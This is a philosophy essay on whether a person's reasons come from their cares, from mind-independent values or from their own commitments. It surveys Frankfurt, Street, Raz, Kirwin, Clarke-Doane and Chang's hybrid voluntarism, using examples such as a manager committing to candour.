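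Frankfurt thinks that a person's deepest cares make him the particular person he is. His example is Agamemnon, who loved both his daughter and the army he commanded. Frankfurt says that when Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter, the person he had been no longer existed. Velleman objects that Agamemnon survived the sacrifice, since he later came home and was murdered by his wife. He also quotes a philosopher who wrote that he was essentially a forty-year-old man with two small boys and ageing parents, and wonders whether the writer still believed this once the boys had grown up.

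Frankfurt could give up the claim about identity and claim only that a person needs something settled to choose by. This would still count against radical choice, but it wouldn't show that the person can't change what is settled. A woman deciding whether to emigrate has to rely on some of her cares, and she might revise those same cares next year by relying on others.

### Forming a care for a reason

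In *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, John Davenport argues that people can recognise a value and form a new care in response to it, even if that value doesn't connect with anything they already want. He calls this projective motivation and distinguishes it from an instant decision.

Suppose a retired engineer learns that people in his town are dying alone. He has never been interested in hospices, but he judges that sitting with the dying would be worthwhile. He does it every week, and after some months he cares about it deeply. On Davenport's account, the engineer acted on what he took to be a good reason, so he didn't merely pick something to care about. He also needn't have discovered a love he already had. Davenport adds that the engineer may not fully see the value of such work until he has committed himself to it.

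Frankfurt could ask why the engineer took up this cause rather than another he thinks worthwhile, such as preserving dying languages. Perhaps the engineer remembers how his own father died, in which case an earlier care explains the new one. If nothing about him explains the choice, he seems to have picked one worthwhile cause from many.

Davenport can reasonably reply that the engineer needs a good reason for the cause he took up, but not a further reason to prefer it to every other good cause. Someone who visits one lonely neighbour has a reason for the visit even if another neighbour is just as lonely. But this reply assumes that the engineer's reason doesn't depend on his existing cares, which Frankfurt denies, so it will persuade only people who already doubt Frankfurt's account of importance.

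Davenport also doubts that some of Frankfurt's examples involve real necessity. In one, American officers refused to carry out the launch procedures for nuclear missiles when they believed the order was not a drill. Davenport suggests that they may only have found it much harder than they expected. It is difficult to tell, even in one's own case, whether something is impossible to will or just very hard.

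### Whether the beloved must be worth loving

Susan Wolf agrees with Frankfurt that love is a distinct source of reasons. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2009), she gives the examples of visiting her brother in hospital and staying up all night to sew her daughter a Halloween costume. She does these things out of love, not for her own happiness or because morality requires them. But she thinks that love tends to make a life meaningful only when its object is worth loving, so an account of meaning has to allow for some kind of objective value. In a 2014 reply to her critics, she adds that nobody can determine what is worthy from a completely neutral and impersonal point of view.

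Frankfurt thinks that love can make a life meaningful whether or not its object is worthy. He says in *The Reasons of Love* (quoted in The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love*) that the function of love is to make people's lives meaningful, not to make people good. Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, imagines someone whose deepest desire is to spend her evenings howling at the moon. Oddly, if she loved this wholeheartedly and understood both it and herself, Frankfurt would have no grounds for saying that she had made a mistake.

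Frankfurt's best reply is that most people who pity the howler imagine that she is lonely and wants friends, but has no time for them because she spends her evenings howling. In that case, he can agree that something has gone wrong, because she is neglecting things she cares about. If she cares about nothing that the howling keeps her from, it is less clear what she is missing, although many people will still think she is wasting her life.

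Wolf's examples of family and friends suit Frankfurt's view fairly well, since people don't usually consider whether a brother is worthy before visiting him. Wolf's view is more convincing about pursuits and ideals that people can take up or decline. Someone drawn to the ideal of irreverence may wonder whether it is worth living by, and that question seems to involve more than whether they could come to love it.

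### Korsgaard on the logic of caring

Frankfurt holds that morality has authority over a person only if he cares about it or about something it serves. In *Morality and the Logic of Caring*, her published comment on his lectures, Korsgaard (2006) argues that caring about anything may ultimately commit a person to morality. Her earlier argument about the value of humanity suggests how. A mother who treats her love for her son as a source of reasons seems to assume that her concerns matter because they are a person's concerns. If so, it is hard for her to deny that other people's concerns matter too.

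If this argument works, someone could know all about himself and the things he loves and still get something wrong. For example, he might care nothing for strangers and fail to see that his own way of reasoning commits him to considering them.

Frankfurt can reply that the mother doesn't rely on any claim about people in general. She helps this boy because she loves him, and she can consistently care nothing about other people's sons. This seems right as far as it goes. Korsgaard needs a further premise about what a reason is to get from the mother's concerns to everyone's, and Frankfurt doesn't have to accept it. According to a 2010 review in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, Korsgaard also misunderstands how Frankfurt relates the self to the will.

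Frankfurt gives another argument in the lectures against basing morality on reason alone. He says that people don't respond to sinners as they do to fools, so immorality can't just be a mistake in reasoning. This argument is less effective against Korsgaard, because someone who claims a standing for himself that he denies to others may be reasoning badly, and people can still resent him for it.

### Where the questions stop

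Adrian Piper's main objection concerns an older part of Frankfurt's theory. In 1971 Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as the smoker's desire not to want one. The second-order desire was supposed to show where the smoker himself stood. But the smoker could also ask whether he wanted to have that desire, and his answer would be a third-order desire that he could question in the same way. Frankfurt said a person could end this series without arbitrariness by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires.

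Piper replies that someone who stops asking because she is tired or unwilling to continue gives no authority to the desire she stops at. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of a later book, she adds that nobody can simply decide that no questions remain. She argues that if people could judge their desires only by other desires, they would doubt every one of them and could never act wholeheartedly. Since people often do act decisively, she concludes that they must have some rational standard that is not itself a desire. She thinks the desire for friendship meets such a standard and the desire to howl at the moon does not.

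Scanlon reports that Frankfurt later described decisive commitment as a decision that a person makes for a reason. We can then ask what makes that reason a good one. The Stanford lectures suggest a better answer. A wholehearted lover stops asking because he can't help loving what he loves and has no wish to change this, not because he chooses where to stop or gets tired. Frankfurt compares him to Descartes, who on Frankfurt's reading could not rely on reason until he trusted what his own mind could not help accepting.

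In a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper argues that wholeheartedness does no better than decisiveness. Piper considers a utilitarian who believes she would do anything to maximise well-being, then finds that she can't bring herself to do a particular thing. Piper thinks this shows only that the utilitarian was wrong about what she was prepared to do.

Piper is right that being unable to give something up doesn't justify it. But people can't justify the basic rules of logic without using them, and few conclude that all reasoning is arbitrary. Frankfurt can therefore answer the charge that the lover's justifications might just as well have stopped somewhere else, though he offers no further justification for where they do stop and thinks none exists. The comparison with logic is limited, because people mostly share the same basic rules of logic and can use them to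 settle disagreements, whereas they love different things.

### People who are of two minds

Frankfurt's answer to Piper works only for people who love wholeheartedly. He acknowledges that people are often so conflicted that one can say only that part of them loves a thing and part of them doesn't, but to keep the discussion simple, he stipulates that lovers never waver. He concludes that wholehearted love is the only legitimate authority on what a person should care about, so he has much less to tell someone whose love is divided.

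People with divided loves are also the most likely to adopt an ideal. A father who is ashamed of shouting at his children, but also rather proud of his temper, may well need to set himself a standard of patience. A father who is already patient, and loves being so, has little need for such a standard.

One of Frankfurt's own examples raises a similar difficulty. A mother tries to give up her child for the child's good and finds that she can't. Davenport points out that she is struggling against her love, so the necessity in her case is weaker than the kind a person could not even want to oppose. Frankfurt's official account of love describes only the stronger kind.

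Frankfurt's remedy for ambivalence is for the person to identify with one desire and treat the other as not part of himself, even if he still feels it. Velleman thinks this can be harmful, and gives the example of Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The man insisted that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him, and Freud traced his illness to this effort to repress his hatred. Velleman concludes that the man should have accepted the hatred as part of himself and let it mix with his love. He suspects that people are attracted to wholeheartedness because their own mixed feelings frighten them.

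Frankfurt could answer that he recommends rejecting a desire openly, whereas the Rat Man hid his hatred from himself. Velleman acknowledges the difference but doubts that open rejection would have been much healthier. A single patient, seen through Freud's disputed theory, can't show that disowning a desire is generally bad. Velleman also appeals to ordinary experience, in which people angry with someone they love often do better to admit the anger than to treat it as alien.

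The other remedy in the lectures is self-knowledge. The short-tempered father may find, on reflection, that he cares far more about his children being at ease with him than about winning arguments. But there may not yet be a fact about which he loves more. A year of trying to be patient might change what he loves, and Frankfurt accepts that people can sometimes influence what they love in such indirect ways.

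Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person who can't resolve a conflict within himself must either separate one part of himself from the other or put up with the turmoil. The father seems to have another option, which is to take patience as his standard and try to live up to it while admitting that the temper is still his own.

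## The view that values are found in the world

Frankfurt thought that someone who fully understood himself and the things he loved would have nothing else to get right. A normative realist disagrees, because this person might still love things that aren't worth loving or be indifferent to things that matter. Sharon Street, who argues against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), defines it as the view that at least some facts about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and judgements about what is good. Many anti-realists accept that a man can have a reason he hasn't noticed, but they say this is because he would recognise it if he thought carefully enough. Realists think he might have the reason even if he would never recognise it.

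### Coming to see a value

People who enjoy a friendship or a piece of music usually feel that they are responding to something good. Someone angry about an unjust verdict doesn't suppose that it would become just if he stopped minding. Claire Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, says that learning to value something can also feel like coming to see its value. Mark Rothko's paintings used to bore her, partly because she thought of them as big red squares. When she came to like them, they seemed to her to have always had a strange depth that she had been unable to see. A friend can help with this kind of learning. In another of her examples, someone who doesn't enjoy classical music is very aware that life is short and precious, so a friend plays them a Beethoven movement that expresses gratitude for being alive and points out the passages he finds most moving.

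Kirwin argues that people sometimes feel they have lost the ability to see a value. She is replying to the objection that people may just think well of whatever they currently like. In her twenties, she went alone to European art-house films, and now she watches reruns of crime dramas. She still believes the films are good, but she thinks she has lost the patience they require.

Kirwin doesn't claim that only realists can explain these experiences. Frankfurt could say that the listener found out what he was capable of loving. New members of a cult may also feel that they are seeing clearly for the first time, so feeling that one has discovered a value is weak evidence that the value was there.

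### Indifference to future agony

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who knows all the facts but seems to care about the wrong things. The man knows that he will be in agony next month unless he takes a pill today. He understands what the agony will be like and thinks about it calmly, but he has no desire to avoid it, and taking the pill wouldn't serve anything else he wants. Parfit thought the man plainly had a reason to take the pill. If all reasons came from a person's desires, the man would have no reason to take it, so Parfit concluded that some reasons must come from somewhere else.

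Parfit (2001) argues in *Rationality and Reasons* that if every reason comes from a desire, a reason to want something must come from another desire, such as a desire for its effects. Nobody could then have a reason to want a thing for its own sake, because a desire can't be a reason for having that same desire. Someone might prefer to postpone an ordeal even though he knows this will make it more painful. Parfit says desire-based theories give no grounds for calling this preference contrary to reason.

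Frankfurt could call the man who won't take the pill crazy, as he does Hume's man who would rather have the world destroyed than his finger scratched. But if the first man cares about nothing that the agony would affect, Frankfurt has trouble saying that the man has a reason to avoid it.

David Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, defends the view that reasons depend on a person's attitudes. He points out that Parfit himself thinks a sensation is agony only if the person feeling it dislikes it, and that people have no reasons for these dislikes. Sobel argues that such a dislike may well be a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, because the person is feeling what he dislikes. Parfit's main answer concerns a man who could take a pill to prevent future pain. Parfit says that the man's dislike lies in the future, and that subjectivists can count only the desires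 he has now or would have now after informed deliberation. Sobel thinks this account of subjectivism is too narrow. If future dislikes count, the man has a reason to take the pill because he will hate the pain when it comes.

Parfit also imagined someone who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street observes that if the indifference ends when Tuesday arrives, the man's earlier and later selves are in conflict. An anti-realist can say that his Tuesday self has good reason to complain.

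The agony example suggests that a person can have a reason that isn't explained by anything he now cares about. This is a problem for Frankfurt, but it doesn't show that anything is valuable regardless of how anyone feels, because agony itself involves dislike. Realists need further arguments to show that friendship, music or justice would be worth caring about no matter what attitudes people had.

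### Choosing among worthwhile things

Realists can still accept that people have plenty to choose. In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) defends value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, not all forms of one supreme value, and that even a life as good as it could be will miss some of them. A woman who could become either a surgeon or a cellist has to choose, but both lives are worthwhile before she does. As Raz puts it in *Reason, Reasons, Normativity*, reason recognises reasons but does not make them reasons.

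*Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work in Times Higher Education, illustrates his view of choice with someone who gets a small pay rise and could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. He has clear reasons for both, but they are so different that neither set seems stronger, and the two don't seem equal either. Ruth Chang calls a similar relation parity. He can use reason to see that both options are eligible, but then he simply has to decide. Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, argues that a proper understanding of human action takes such cases for granted. *Beyond Rationalism* explains that if a person's reasons typically don't identify one best option, they can't fully explain why he chose the one he did.

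The woman choosing between becoming a surgeon and becoming a cellist gives up a good that she won't find in the life she chooses. Her choice may seem like picking one of several identical tins in a shop, but a shopper gives up nothing by leaving the other tins. Raz's view also fits Taylor's point that both claims on Sartre's student had weight before he chose.

Raz thinks that some values, such as those of art forms and particular kinds of friendship, come into existence only when people have practices that sustain them. He finds it hard to believe that when Haydn transformed the string quartet, he discovered a form of excellence that had been there unnoticed. Once these values exist, they apply everywhere and can outlast the practices, as the excellence of Greek tragedy has. A practice isn't enough to make something valuable, so a whole society can be wrong about what it values, and argument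 is the way to find out. Other values, including the beauty of sunsets and the value of people themselves, don't depend on practices for their existence.

Raz's view only partly fits Street's definition of realism, since he thinks some values would never have existed if nobody had believed in the practices that sustain them. But he doesn't think an individual can create a value just by deciding to.

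His account also helps explain conflicts between ideals. People judge a Byzantine church and a Gothic church by different standards, and a feature that improves one could spoil the other. They can call both churches good without contradicting themselves, because each is good by the standards of its kind. Similarly, frankness that makes someone an excellent critic might make him a poor host, and both ideals could be worth living by.

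### Why people value different things

People differ greatly in what they value without anyone being mistaken, which may seem odd if values are there for everyone to find. Kirwin discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder in which Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it. Ronnie therefore has a reason to go to a party, and Bradley has a reason to stay away. Most philosophers think such reasons come from people's preferences. Even Thomas Nagel, a realist about much else, wrote that one would have to be "dotty" to think the value of such personal pursuits lies in the things pursued.

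Kirwin argues that these differences are compatible with realism, because people differ in their ability to see particular values. She compares this to ordinary expertise. When several people enter a professor's study, the janitor notices a banana skin in the paper bin, a botanist notices a rare orchid, and a detective notices signs of a possible crime. All of these things are really there. Similarly, someone who grew up with classical music, or who has unusually sharp hearing, may hear something good in it that other people miss.

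She explains love in a similar way. She thinks parents' love puts them in an unusually good position to see how wonderful their children really are, whereas Frankfurt thinks the love is what makes the children valuable to them. Other people's children may be just as wonderful, but most of us don't know them well enough to see it.

Kirwin applies her account even to ice cream. She prefers peanut-butter-cup but thinks vanilla is good too, and doesn't claim that either is better. Someone who dislikes all ice cream is missing something, but he isn't mistaken or to blame, just as a colour-blind person isn't mistaken about the colours he can't see. Ronnie and Bradley have different reasons because they have different preferences. But Kirwin thinks Ronnie's preference is an ability to see what is good about dancing, and that his reason ultimately comes from that value.

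Some of these abilities may be incompatible. Kirwin believes opera is valuable and that she could learn to appreciate it, but she suspects immersing herself in its bourgeois world would weaken her socialist commitments. Tolstoy, who was appalled by the suffering involved in producing an opera, saw something real that opera lovers may have to overlook. So a person might have to choose which values to become good at seeing.

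A realist still needs some way to tell whether a person is seeing a value or merely likes something. The woman whose deepest desire is to howl at the moon could say that she has a rare ability to appreciate howling. Kirwin says that seeing differently doesn't make everything valuable, and compares a mistake about value to a student's seeing pink elephants in the professor's study. But other people can check a room for elephants, whereas to judge the value of howling they would have to rely on the kind of argument Raz recommends, and it is unclear whether that would settle anything. Kirwin says she is not arguing for realism itself, only removing one objection to it.

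### Street's evolutionary challenge

Street argues that realists can't explain how evolved creatures would have come to know about independent values. Her argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If that influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, most judgements about value are probably false.
3. If natural selection instead led people towards those truths, realists need to explain how, and a rival scientific explanation is better.
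4. Realists must accept one of these two options, and neither is acceptable.

For the first step, Street points out that people in many cultures think they should protect their own lives, do more for their children than for strangers, and return favours. Creatures that attacked their young or ran towards predators would have left few descendants. She thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, and that human moral judgements developed from these tendencies rather than being inherited directly. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

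For the second step, Street compares human beings to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat. He might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. A realist may answer that people can correct their judgements about value by reflection. Street replies that they can test these judgements only against other judgements about value, so reflection won't help much if most of them were wrong to begin with.

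The third step compares two explanations of why people think they should look after their children. On the tracking account, this belief is true, and recognising such truths helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce. On what Street calls the adaptive link account, ancestors with this belief looked after their children and so left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. She thinks the adaptive link account is simpler and clearer. Noticing a predator has an obvious benefit, but it is much less obvious why noticing an independent truth about value would help. The adaptive link account can also explain why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of them now think is unjustified.

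Frankfurt can accept all this because, on his view, a father's love gives the father reasons even if natural selection explains why he feels it.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Marc Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Knut Skarsaune (2011) gives a different reply, taking a single normative claim and arguing that a realist can accept one of Street's options if the claim is true and the other if it is false.

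The claim that agony is usually bad for the person who suffers it shows how such an argument might work. If the claim is true, natural selection gave people a true belief by making them hate being injured, although it did so only because injuries are dangerous. If it is false, people are wrong about one of the things they are surest of, so the sceptical conclusion that Street finds far-fetched is correct.

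Street could object that this uses a judgement about value to show that judgements about value are reliable. A realist can answer that nobody can check eyesight without relying on some of the senses either. But we have a good explanation of why accurate eyesight helped animals survive, and this reply includes no similar explanation for value. The reply is most convincing about agony. People probably also evolved to feel that they owe far more to their own children than to strangers, and it is harder to be confident that this feeling happens to be correct.

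### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) holds that when people talk about what is good or what they ought to do, they often state mind-independent truths, and that they know many of these truths. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane agrees, but he argues that people who know many facts about value would still have to decide what to do. He thinks this kind of realism leaves out something that many realists wanted.

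Clarke-Doane develops an example of Street's, in which two communities use the word "good" for different properties. Street says that nothing independent of both communities' attitudes makes one use better than the other. Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths. Clarke-Doane accepts this reply but says the communities can still disagree about how to act.

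Suppose that killing one person is the only way to save five, and that we really ought to do it. Another community decides by a different standard, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", and by that standard one ought-twin not to kill. Both claims are true, and they don't contradict each other, because they are about different properties. A visitor who knows both facts still has to decide whether to kill. She ought to be guided by what she ought to do, but she also ought-twin to be guided by what she ought-twin to do. Finding out which property her own word "ought" refers to wouldn't help her decide either.

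Clarke-Doane considers four replies that Williamson might give. One is that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that the visitor is trying to work out what to do, not what would motivate her, and that her knowledge hasn't settled what to do.

Another reply is that "ought" may refer to a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different properties. One community's property is more natural, perhaps because its members like foods containing a certain chemical element, but nobody would conclude that they had better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative word, the other community can have its own version of that word too.

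Williamson could also deny that the property ought-twin exists, but this would conflict with his view that there is a property for every normative predicate. Clarke-Doane says that even if "ought" had no rival, people could still ask whether to be guided by what they ought to do.

The most basic reply is that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means. If it is a factual relation between knowledge and a decision, the other community can have its own relation, "settling-twin", and the visitor must decide which to go by. If calling the matter settled expresses a practical commitment, the commitment has ended her deliberation and she needed no further knowledge. He thinks only some non-cognitivists avoid the problem. These non-cognitivists hold that asking what one ought to do is the same as asking what to do, and that a person answers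 by forming an intention or something like one.

A realist may doubt that the visitor has a real question. If she fully accepts that she ought to kill the one, hesitating may look like weakness of will. The facts about ought-twin may seem as irrelevant to her as the rules of a game she isn't playing. But Clarke-Doane can ask why she follows the facts about ought and not those about ought-twin, and the answer seems to be something about her, such as her upbringing or her commitments.

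Clarke-Doane suggests that people may not need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning has to know that the child will die without help and that she can reach him, but she doesn't also have to know that it would be good to save him.

If Clarke-Doane is right, discovering values would not remove the need to decide. People in Raz's cases have to decide because their reasons don't single out one option, but on Clarke-Doane's view they have to decide even when they know one option is best. The manager who used to flatter people could learn beyond doubt that candour is better than flattery, and she would still have to decide whether to live by it. Clarke-Doane's view doesn't support Sartre's claim that people invent their values, since the visitor's decision makes nothing right or wrong.

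## The view that commitment creates some of our reasons

Raz thinks that when a person has good reasons for each of two careers, and stronger reasons for neither, she simply has to decide. Ruth Chang thinks the person can go further by committing herself to one career, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. Chang calls this view hybrid voluntarism. It is voluntarist because it includes reasons that people create by an act of will, and hybrid because it also includes reasons they have regardless of what they will.

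### Given reasons and will-based reasons

Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, asks what makes being good with numbers a reason to become an accountant. A realist might say that accounting is a valuable career for people with this talent. Others would say that the person wants to spend her days working with numbers. On either answer, the person can't create or remove the reason at will. Chang illustrates this for desires with an example adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone offered you a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you couldn't produce that desire just by willing it, though you could want to eat the mud for the money or ask a hypnotist to give you the desire.

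Chang calls a reason "given" when its source is outside a person's voluntary control. Given reasons therefore include both the realist's reasons and those that Frankfurt traces to love. A "will-based" reason has its source in the person's own willing. For Chang, making a commitment means willing that a consideration count as a reason for oneself. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang imagines someone who takes the sweet sound of the harp as a reason to play it. The sound is her reason, but it counts as one because she wills it to.

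The idea that commitment creates reasons may seem like magic, and Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, tries to make it less mysterious by comparing it to naming a baby. If parents name their son Winston, that is his name because they gave it to him. She thinks this doesn't even require a custom of naming, since a castaway alone on an island could name a ball. The comparison shows that people can make some things true by their say-so. But it is harder to see how say-so could create a reason, because a reason counts for or against what a person does, whereas a ball's name doesn't require anyone to do anything.

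### When the given reasons run out

Chang thinks that will-based reasons affect what a person should do only when her given reasons don't determine which option she should take. If she has stronger given reasons for one option, no commitment can reverse that. This separates Chang's view from radical choice. On her view, Sartre's student owes something to his mother and his country before he decides anything. But if neither claim is stronger, he can commit himself to one of them.

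To explain why a person should commit to an option rather than just pick one, Chang considers someone who is choosing between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. He has investigated both careers, imagined himself in each and asked people he trusts for advice. He is as sure as he needs to be that his reasons don't settle the matter, just as someone can be sure she turned off the lights. It would be irrational for him to keep checking his reasoning. Yet it also seems wrong for him to pick a career as he might pick a can of soup, and many sensible people in his position would go on deliberating. Chang thinks they are working out which career to commit to, and are no longer trying to find out which one they have more reason to pursue.

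A critic could say that people hesitate over careers only because so much is at stake, and that they never quite stop suspecting they have missed something. Chang's explanation also depends on the given reasons really leaving some choices open.

### The slightly better-paid career

If the choice between philosophy and the trapeze is one of these, the two careers need not be equally good for him. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show this. Suppose the circus offers him an extra £500 a year.

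1. Neither of the original careers is better for him than the other.
2. The circus career is better with the extra £500 than without it.
3. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid circus career would be better than philosophy.
4. But the extra £500 does not make the circus career better than philosophy.
5. So the original careers were not equally good.

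If two bags of flour balance exactly, an extra spoonful in one tips the scales. The extra pay doesn't settle the choice between the careers, so the careers were not exactly balanced.

One response is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other comparison between them holds. Chang thinks they can be compared and stand in a fourth relation, parity. She starts with an unpaid job at a bankrupt circus that has no safety net, which is clearly worse than a good career in philosophy. Suppose the circus job improves in tiny steps, with slightly more pay or a slightly better net, until it becomes the career he is actually considering. Chang thinks that one tiny improvement can't make two comparable options incomparable. If so, the careers are still comparable at the end. But this reasoning resembles the old argument that removing one grain from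 a heap of sand always leaves a heap, which absurdly implies that a single grain is a heap. Chang's argument makes parity plausible but doesn't prove that it exists.

Another response is that one career is better but he doesn't know which. This is often true of careers, since nobody knows in advance what thirty years in a job will be like. It is less convincing in simpler cases. Chang describes someone comparing how a cup of coffee and a cup of tea taste to her. She may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the original tea but still not better than the coffee. She has both cups in front of her, so it is unclear what further fact she could be missing.

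The British philosopher John Broome has defended the main rival explanation, which is vagueness. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary, and for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Broome thinks "better than" works the same way. If the circus offered an extra million pounds a year, the circus career might clearly be better than philosophy. For some range of smaller raises, Chang says it is false that the circus career is better. Broome says it is neither true nor false, so on his view the fourth step of the argument is not quite true and there is no need for a fourth relation.

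Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases of baldness by stipulation without leaving anything unresolved, but they can't settle a choice between careers that way. Broome's defenders can answer that the question of which career is better matters much more than the question of who is bald. It is hard to decide between the two views by thinking about examples, because "it isn't better" and "it isn't clearly better" feel much the same to someone making the choice.

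The dispute matters for commitment because Chang says in a footnote that will-based reasons have a role only when the given reasons are on a par. If Broome is right, committing to the circus may be more like deciding where a blurred line should fall than like adding a reason on one side.

### Commitment in love

*Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) begins with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You generally have no reason to pay for a stranger's theatre ticket, but you may have one if Harry is your friend or lover. If he is the barista you chat to every morning, you have a reason to tip him well and ask about his pet, but probably not to give him a kidney. Chang hypothesizes that you have special reasons to help a lover because you have committed yourself to him.

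Chang distinguishes this kind of commitment from a promise. A promise requires another person to recognise it, whereas someone could commit herself to Brad Pitt while alone in her living room. Chang also describes a typical Hollywood plot in which Jill won't commit to Jack until he commits to her. Jill wants him to resolve that she is "the one", not to make the sort of promise he might make about picking up her dry cleaning. He resolves this privately before the wedding, and Chang thinks his vows would ring hollow if he hadn't.

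Being committed to someone is also different from believing that they are wonderful. If there is good evidence that Harry is wonderful, everyone who sees it should believe it, but they won't all be committed to him.

The comparison with the barista doesn't test Chang's hypothesis fairly, because lovers have a shared history and love each other, as well as being committed. Frankfurt could say that the love explains the special reasons. A father's love for his new daughter seems to give him reason to get up for her at night without any commitment. Chang's better example is an on-again, off-again relationship with Harry. After several years, you have reasons for and against committing to him, and neither set is decisive. One evening you resolve that he is the one. Chang thinks you may now have a special reason to empty his bedpan when he is ill, which you didn't have that morning. Your history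 and feelings haven't changed, so the commitment is the obvious explanation. Someone who disagrees has to say that you had this reason all along, or that you still don't have it.

Chang also allows people to commit themselves without noticing. After living with a man for a few years, a woman may find that most of her long-term plans now include him. Chang requires only that a commitment be something a person could decide to make. This is realistic, but it raises the same difficulty as Sartre's idea of a project that a person has without ever having decided on it. If the woman never noticed committing herself, it is hard to tell whether she willed anything or just came to care about him.

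### People whose reasons differ

Chang uses commitment to explain why people in similar situations can have different reasons. She observes that some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street, while others have most reason to teach, scuba dive or work for a political cause. She thinks these differences express who people are, and that facts about their psychology and surroundings can't plausibly explain them. In her view, people partly make themselves into someone who has most reason to spend weekends at wild parties, or at home with a book.

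This is less persuasive than the example of Harry. A person who loves quiet and another who loves crowds already have different given reasons, and Kirwin would add that they may be good at seeing different values. To find a difference that only commitment could explain, we would need two people with the same tastes, talents and upbringing, and such people are rare.

Dalsotto's (2026) defence of the hybrid view starts from disagreement. In *Externalism about Reasons and the Problem of Reasonable Disagreement*, Dalsotto distinguishes discovered reasons, which come from facts about what is valuable, from created reasons, which come from commitment. A driver who is about to hit a pedestrian has a reason to turn the wheel, and no reasonable person would dispute it. But sincere and well-informed people can disagree about whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher. Dalsotto argues that realists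 tend to treat one side of such a disagreement as mistaken, because they think all reasons come from facts about value. If people can also create reasons, both sides may be right.

Dalsotto is probably too hard on realists. Raz already holds that a person's reasons often make several options eligible, so he needn't say that either person is mistaken. Created reasons also probably don't explain disagreement. If one woman commits herself to law and another to philosophy, each has a new reason that applies only to her. They will choose differently, but that doesn't mean they disagree about what either of them should do.

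### Committing to candour

The manager who decided to stop flattering people had reasons for candour, such as her staff's trust. She also had reasons to stay tactful, since tact spares people's feelings and makes an office pleasant to work in. Suppose these given reasons are on a par. If tact also saved her ten minutes a week, it would be a slightly better policy, but still not better than candour.

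When a manager commits herself to candour, she wills that the honesty of a remark count for more in her own conduct. If her given reasons for criticising a colleague's poor draft and for praising it gently are on a par, her commitment gives her most reason to criticise it. Another manager in the same position who committed herself to tact would have most reason to be gentle. On Chang's view, neither would be making a mistake.

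The commitment has limits. If the colleague's mother died that morning, the manager has much stronger reason to leave the criticism until another day, and her commitment can't change that. If the draft hides a safety fault, even the tactful manager has to point it out. The commitment makes candour matter more only in the manager's own life, and doesn't make candour more valuable in general or give her staff any new reason to be candid.

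She also couldn't make a worthless ideal worth living by. Critics of voluntarism often imagine a Mafioso who gives himself a reason to kill his enemies by willing their deaths. Chang agrees that this is a serious problem for those who think all reasons come from the will. On her own view, the Mafioso has overwhelming given reasons not to kill, so his commitment can't justify killing. But Schaab (2019) explains in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* that Chang allows that he could create some reason to kill, which his other reasons would always defeat. She thinks there may be little difference between having such a reason and having none. Frankfurt would disagree, since he thought a sudden desire to shoot his son would give him no reason at all to do it.

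Schaab also describes a harder case, in which Jane's given reasons don't settle whether she should become a banker or a painter. She then wills that the chance to disappoint poor people who apply for loans be a reason for her to become a banker. Since there is nothing wrong with being a banker, this nasty consideration could give her most reason to become one. Chang's rule limits which options a commitment can favour, but Jane's case suggests that Chang also needs a limit on what people can turn into a reason. Schaab thinks that morality provides this limit.

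### Making reasons from nothing

Suppose you have no reason to walk to the next village and no reason not to, and you decide to go. If deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, you would now have one reason to go and none to stay, so you ought to go. But it seems too easy for a decision alone to make that true. Michael Bratman raised this problem, known as the bootstrapping objection, against the idea that intentions are reasons.

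Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, accepts that intentions don't create reasons, but she thinks people have a normative power, which is a capacity to create reasons by willing them. Someone who uses it to commit herself to candour wills that this very act of will give her a reason to be candid, which is more than intending to be candid. But willing this seems no harder than intending, so the distinction alone doesn't answer the objection. Chang's rule about given reasons helps more, because the manager had good reasons for candour before she committed herself and so has not justified something that had nothing in its favour.

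The manager has still turned an ideal she was free to pass over into the one she has most reason to follow. A critic might explain this without giving her will any special power, by appealing to a general principle that people have a reason to continue worthwhile projects they have taken up, because otherwise they would never finish anything. Her commitment would then give her a reason in the same way that, on many accounts, a promise does, through a general principle that people have a reason to do what they promise.

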